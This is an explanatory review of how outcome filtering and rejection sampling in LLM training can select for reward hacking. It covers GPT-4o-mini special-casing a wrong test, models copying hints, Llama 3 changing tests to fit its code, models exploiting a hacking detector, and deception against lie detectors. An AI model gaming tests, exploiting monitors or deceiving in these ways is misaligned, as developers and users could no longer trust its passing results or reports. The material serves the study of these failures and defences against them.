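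How far hacking spreads depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models hacked new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did after both were fine-tuned on hacks.

The pool of attempts may also contain more hacks if the developer lets a model retry. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and three other models can start gaming a task by reflecting on their earlier attempts, without further training. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of these attempts as demonstrations could therefore collect many hacks.

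### Training only on honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether hacking can increase when the training set contains no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A general solution fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by writing code that treats that case specially.

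The model first answered problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers then drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these answers with the system prompt deleted, so that the answers appeared to be responses to an ordinary request.

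The resulting model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Deleting the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, however, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

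Perfect imitation can't explain these results, because a perfect imitator of the training set would never hack. Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, wrote that it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered adding special conditions to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. In their view, training made such reasoning more common, and the model acted on it more often when given new problems.

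One reader of the post suggested that the filter might have removed the problems most likely to elicit hacking, leaving those on which the model could talk about a hack but not easily carry it out. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, ten independent draws still include at least one honest answer 65% of the time. Another reader pointed out that the training and test conditions weren't identical, because filtering changed only the training data.

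Some hacks might also have remained in the filtered data. The researchers inspected much of the 146-answer dataset by hand, and removed two or three hacks that the judge model had missed. More seriously, they didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning. If hacking still increased in that case, the reasoning traces couldn't be the whole explanation. One alternative is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't express it. This usually works best between models with the same origin. The results on other models suggest that subliminal learning isn't the full explanation, but it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini.

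Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their experiment used deliberately mismatched prompts and covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. It does show that checking final answers perfectly does not always prevent reward hacking.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer without good reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They drew 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, kept those with the right final answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. For comparison, they trained a model on human-written solutions. Human raters then measured the trace error, the share of correctly answered problems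 whose written solution contains at least one wrong step.

At test time, the models again produced 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model trained to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer.

| Training data | Choice at test time | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with the right answer | majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
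| Human solutions | majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then own solutions with the right answer | majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Own solutions with the right answer | reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Own solutions with the highest reward-model score | reward model | 5.5% | 13.8% |

The first two models reached the right answer about equally often, but the one trained on outcome-filtered solutions made more hidden errors. Adding outcome filtering after training on human solutions reduced wrong answers and left trace error about the same.

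Selecting the solution with the highest reward-model score more than halved the trace error compared with filtering on the final answer, while applying stronger selection. The original model answered about 22% of problems correctly in a single attempt, so keeping only the correct answers applied about 2.2 bits of selection in the first round. Keeping the best of 96 solutions applied up to 5.2 bits. The trace error was probably lower because the reward model had learned to recognize sound steps, although its training labels covered only final answers. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time.

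These figures are noisy because raters checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one or both raters had to find an error. Uesato and colleagues also expect mathematics to be a favourable case, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other domains, bad behaviour may help produce a good outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

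Later work, including the study by Ye and colleagues, confirmed that models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests whether a correct answer depends on a loophole. In one setting, the problem contains a hint that gives away the answer. The researchers replace the hint with a wrong one and see whether the model still answers correctly. A model trained with the hints learned to copy them and failed when they were missing or wrong.

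### Filtering on signals from inside the model

If hacks and honest answers look alike, a developer can try to distinguish them by what happens inside the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how training on an answer would change the model's parameters. They compress this gradient into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint, and sort the fingerprints into two clusters. They then use a strong language model to identify which cluster contains the hacks, based on 16 answers from each.

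They tested the method with a small Qwen model on mathematics and coding problems with hidden hints, and on multiple-choice logic questions that the model could guess. They first ran reinforcement learning until the model was partly hacking. They then sampled new answers, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on a subset of them. One comparison chose the subset at random, which is ordinary rejection fine-tuning. Another chose it with TRACE, the detector from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer. The table gives accuracy without help from the hints for mathematics and coding, and ordinary test accuracy for logic.

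| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Correct answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Correct answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

On code, ordinary rejection fine-tuning made the model worse than it was at the start, even though every training answer had passed. This is probably because many of those answers relied on hints. The starting model solved 49.5% of the coding test problems with hints available, but could solve only 19.6% without relying on them, so about 60% of its passing answers depended on a hint. In mathematics, that share was about 27%, and rejection fine-tuning helped slightly.

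Fingerprint filtering improved all three results, but not to the level of models that never had access to the hints, which reached 48.4% in mathematics and 36.5% on code. The method also becomes less reliable when more than 90% of the answers are hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

A detector is a proxy, and repeated training can expose its weaknesses. Wong and colleagues compared two ways to use a detector during reinforcement learning. Screening drops flagged answers from training, while a penalty lowers their reward. Penalties reduced hacking more, probably because they train the model away from hacks, as GRPO's negative weights do with wrong answers. But when the detector was inaccurate, penalties also damaged coding ability more. In some cases, the model learned to exploit the detector's flaws.

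### Changing the prompt instead of the filter

If honest answers to a prompt that invites hacking can teach a model to hack, the reverse mismatch might teach it not to. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. Recontextualization generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, scores them as usual, and then trains the model on those answers paired with a more permissive prompt. Good answers then teach the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour, and the model at least learns to associate bad answers with a prompt that allowed them.

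In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini generated 50 answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that best met an easily gamed criterion, such as including certain keywords. Fine-tuning increased gaming when the same prompt was used for generation and training, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. When the training prompt was more permissive than the generation prompt, gaming fell below its original level. Training prompts that generally invited the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria reduced gaming more than prompts that named the specific trick. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance exactly how a score can be gamed.

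Recontextualization also reduced deception in a test with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies and a reward model that favoured undetected ones. With a detector that caught 95%, it reduced deception from 11.2% to 6.0%, slightly worse than the 4.4% reached with ordinary training. It also made some models slightly worse at following instructions, which is unsurprising after training on answers that ignore part of the prompt. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, adds that the method reduces sycophancy and the overwriting of evaluation functions.

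Inoculation prompting is a related method that adds a request for the hack to the training prompts and removes the request afterwards. Khalifa and colleagues found that it almost eliminated hacking at test time, but Wong and colleagues found only modest protection that varied widely between runs.

### What counting bits misses

The number of bits measures how strongly a filter selects, but not which traits it selects along with the score. In Countdown-Code, a filter of less than 0.1 bits left in the hacks that later became dominant. In the recontextualization experiment, keeping the best of 50 answers applied up to 4.2 bits of selection regardless of the prompts, yet gaming rose in some cases and fell in others. The number of bits also doesn't measure how a model behaves on tasks outside the filtered data, such as the four test datasets on which GPT-3.5 Turbo hacked more often.

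The earlier covariance formula gives the change in a trait relative to the unfiltered pool of answers, but that pool may already differ from the normal behavior of the model being trained. Suppose 60% of the answers written under a prompt that encourages hacking discuss how to pass the tests, and 50% of the honest answers among them do. Filtering for honesty makes the trait less common. But if only 10% of the model's answers to an ordinary prompt discuss the tests, training on the filtered set with that prompt will teach the model to discuss them five times as often.

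A developer can check for this by sampling the model's own answers under the training prompt and comparing their reasoning and final answers with those in the filtered set. The comparison can find only traits that someone thinks to measure, and it can't show which of them the model will carry over to new tasks.

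## Observation: outcome filtering in deployed systems

For months, researchers outside OpenAI discussed the language model text-davinci-002 as a product of reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had trained it by filtered imitation. The confusion began with how OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the InstructGPT models. The main text presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. A footnote adds that OpenAI trained the versions available to customers on the same feedback data, using "a similar but slightly different training method".

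A researcher writing as Janus then published an essay, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", about text-davinci-002. Mode collapse means a strong bias towards a few outputs. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model gave almost the same noncommittal answer every time. When Janus asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas an older model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly.

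The corrected essay, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, opens with an apology. Several sources had told Janus that OpenAI didn't use RLHF for this model, and none of the dozens of people Janus had talked to about it had questioned the assumption that it did. Readers commenting on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* found the method in an index of models that OpenAI had since published. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

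### What the mistake proves

In this case, even specialists couldn't tell filtered imitation from reinforcement learning by looking at a model's outputs. The case also shows that a model can have very narrow outputs after supervised training alone, though it doesn't establish that the filter narrowed them.

The random numbers are evidence against that explanation. The model usually gave its most likely number a probability of 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% if all 101 numbers were equally likely. An exact filter makes a number more common only if labelers prefer answers that contain it, and they had no obvious reason to prefer 97. The bias may have come from the models that generated the samples. Jan Leike of OpenAI told one reader that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If the earlier models' answers were already concentrated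 on a few numbers, fine-tuning would have copied that pattern.

The share of samples that received a 7 would measure the filter's strength, but only relative to the earlier models, which may already have behaved very differently from any human demonstrator.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. Across several prompts, neither training method consistently made the next token more predictable than under the base model. The post suggests that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's outputs varied, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. One commenter disagreed, having found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive at poetry, and argued that next-token measurements can miss such repetition. For example, a model may end every story at a wedding party but word each one differently.

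Later measurements support the commenter's point about wording. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after each stage of training. In stories from one line of models, an index of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while an index of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

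In that line, supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models removed 62% of the variety of meaning in the base model's outputs, averaged over 15 tasks. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning lost 7%. But their math accuracy also changed less. They solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K's school math problems in a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the first line. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method narrows outputs more for the same improvement.

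Karouzos and colleagues also separated the variety lost by eliminating wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. An exact filter for correctness would cause only the first kind of loss. When they compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following format instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. Something other than removing errors had reduced these models' variety, most likely the small number of sources behind their training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also increase variety, since it can bring a model's variety closer to that of the training examples from either direction.

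### Best-of-n in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a model on the best of its own answers, is "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta's reports on its Llama models, *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), give some of the missing details. For each prompt, Meta drew K answers from a recent version of the model, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tuned on those answers. A model that learned to imitate the selected answers perfectly would behave like best-of-n sampling with n = K.

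| Stage | Score | What Meta kept | Implied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answers for fine-tuning | reward model | best of K; a plot of possible gains runs from K = 1 to 100 | 5.2 bits if K = 100 |
| Llama 3, answers for fine-tuning | reward model | best of K, typically 10 to 30 | 2.0 to 3.5 bits |
| Llama 3, general quality filter | reward model and a Llama 3 checkpoint | top quarter by the first, or full marks from the second | at most 2 bits |
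| Llama 3, code quality filter | earlier Llama 3 models | full marks for correctness and style | depends on the share that passed |

The best-of-n figures are upper bounds for one round. A sample could pass the general quality filter on either score, so at least a quarter of the samples survived, and the filter applied at most 2 bits of selection. Some of that selection may only have changed the mix of prompts.

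Selection also built up over several rounds. Each of the first three RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat was trained only on samples from the previous version. With an unchanged reward model, three rounds of best-of-10 would amount to best-of-1,000, or about 8.5 bits. Meta used the best reward model available at each stage, so selection for any fixed score was probably weaker than that.

The third version had become worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta treated this as forgetting and added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which it says fixed the problem. Those samples were model outputs that had already been selected, so they couldn't keep the model close to human demonstrations as fixed reference data would.

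Sampling temperature and system prompts also affect how the bits should be read, because the cap of K is relative to the distribution that produced the candidates. When Meta drew 10 to 100 samples from Llama 2-Chat, the highest rewards came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, which make unlikely answers more common before selection begins. In later rounds of Llama 3, Meta also added system prompts to steer the style of the candidates. An answer could therefore become more than K times as common as it would be from the same model at its ordinary temperature and without the extra prompt.

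Meta checked Llama 2-Chat for overoptimization with a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that its own reward model's scores were diverging from human preferences. When GPT-4 replaced Meta's reward model as the judge, Llama 2-Chat's advantage over ChatGPT shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. These checks can reveal errors specific to one scorer, but not errors that all the scorers share.

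For later versions, Meta combined rejection sampling with PPO and published the weight of the KL penalty, which was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The weight alone isn't enough to determine how far the model moved.

### When failed answers get another chance

The share of answers kept is a poor measure of selection if the developer revises the failures. Meta's strict filter on code quality at first lowered benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. The revisions brought difficult prompts back and raised the share kept, but every answer in the training set still had to pass the filter.

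Llama 3 also learned from about a million synthetic coding dialogues. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, and a program ran the tests. After a failure, the model could fix its code or change the tests to fit the code, and Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Meta takes this as a sign that the model learned from the feedback, but a pass could also come from a weaker test, as it did in the Countdown-Code experiments.

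Computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen, keyboard and command line, rely on retries even more. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that begins with instructional videos from sites such as YouTube. A model scores each video from 0 to 5 for how clearly it demonstrates a task. The pipeline breaks the demonstrated tasks into reusable parts, combines the parts into new tasks and builds a program to verify success on each. An agent then attempts the tasks on virtual machines. If it fails partway through, the system returns to a saved state and lets it try again with feedback. The pipeline chooses what data to collect in the next round based on the trained model's weaknesses.

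Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent completes each one half the time. Without retries, it finishes the task once in 1,024 attempts on average, so keeping only the successes applies 10 bits of selection. If the agent can retry each stage from a saved state, it finishes nearly every task, after an average of about 20 stage attempts. An outsider who counted only finished tasks would infer almost no selection, although the resulting trajectories are as unusual as before. Feedback between retries can move them even further from the agent's normal behaviour. To estimate the selection in such a pipeline, an outsider needs to know the number of failed stage attempts as well as failed tasks.

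### Imitating a reinforcement-learned model

DeepSeek-R1 combines filtering with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling and another round of supervised fine-tuning came next, then a second round of reinforcement learning. The later fine-tuning set had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, according to a history of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek had dropped scores for individual reasoning steps, partly because it expected a model trained on them to hack the reward.

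The strength of the filter depends on the fraction of candidates kept, not on the size of the fine-tuning set. If the developers drew 1.6 million candidates to get 800,000 samples, they applied 1 bit of selection, and if they drew 16 million, they applied 4.3 bits. Neither figure includes selection from the reinforcement learning that had already shaped the candidates.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This step was ordinary imitation, but the demonstrator was the result of reinforcement learning and filtering. Olmo 3's developers then used reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and one other model in the fine-tuning that removed 62% of variety. A developer who uses only behaviour cloning can therefore still inherit optimization from someone else's pipeline.

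### Selecting the people who demonstrate

OpenAI selected its human demonstrators as well as model samples. For InstructGPT, it chose labelers who did well on a test of identifying and responding to sensitive prompts. These labelers wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' answers, so the test influenced both what the models imitated and which answers the reward model scored highly. If one applicant in eight passed, the test would amount to 3 bits of selection.

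OpenAI tested part of the effect by asking other labelers, who had not taken the screening test or produced training data, to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. These labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. This suggests that its appeal wasn't limited to the screened group, but it doesn't show how a model trained on demonstrations from the unscreened labelers would have behaved.

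### What outsiders can calculate

Some developers disclose the sources of their training data without explaining how they selected from them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. The report quotes the system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. That description would fit a pipeline whether it kept half of its model-written answers or a thousandth of them.

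The system card for OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models identifies one filtering step, in which OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. This step selects text by subject, so it doesn't show how strongly any later stage favoured high-scoring answers.

When a developer releases both the base model and the finished one, outsiders can measure the KL divergence between them, but the result covers all of post-training. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints let them measure each stage separately, though the baseline is still a model of general text and not of a particular group of demonstrators.

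A developer could make the calculation possible for a closed model by publishing a few figures without releasing any data:

- the source of the candidates, including how any source model was trained and the prompts and temperature used to sample from it
- the score, the passing mark, the number of candidates per prompt and the share kept, broken down by type of task
- the number of retries and training rounds, and the share of fixed human data in each round
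- the finished model's KL divergence from a model trained on the unfiltered human demonstrations
- the rates of a few known harmful or dishonest behaviours before and after each filter

For text-davinci-002, the first two items would have been enough to correct the mistake about its training, but not to settle whether the filter narrowed its outputs. To test that, someone would need to fine-tune a second model on the same number of samples, chosen at random from the same earlier models' outputs, and ask it for a random number.
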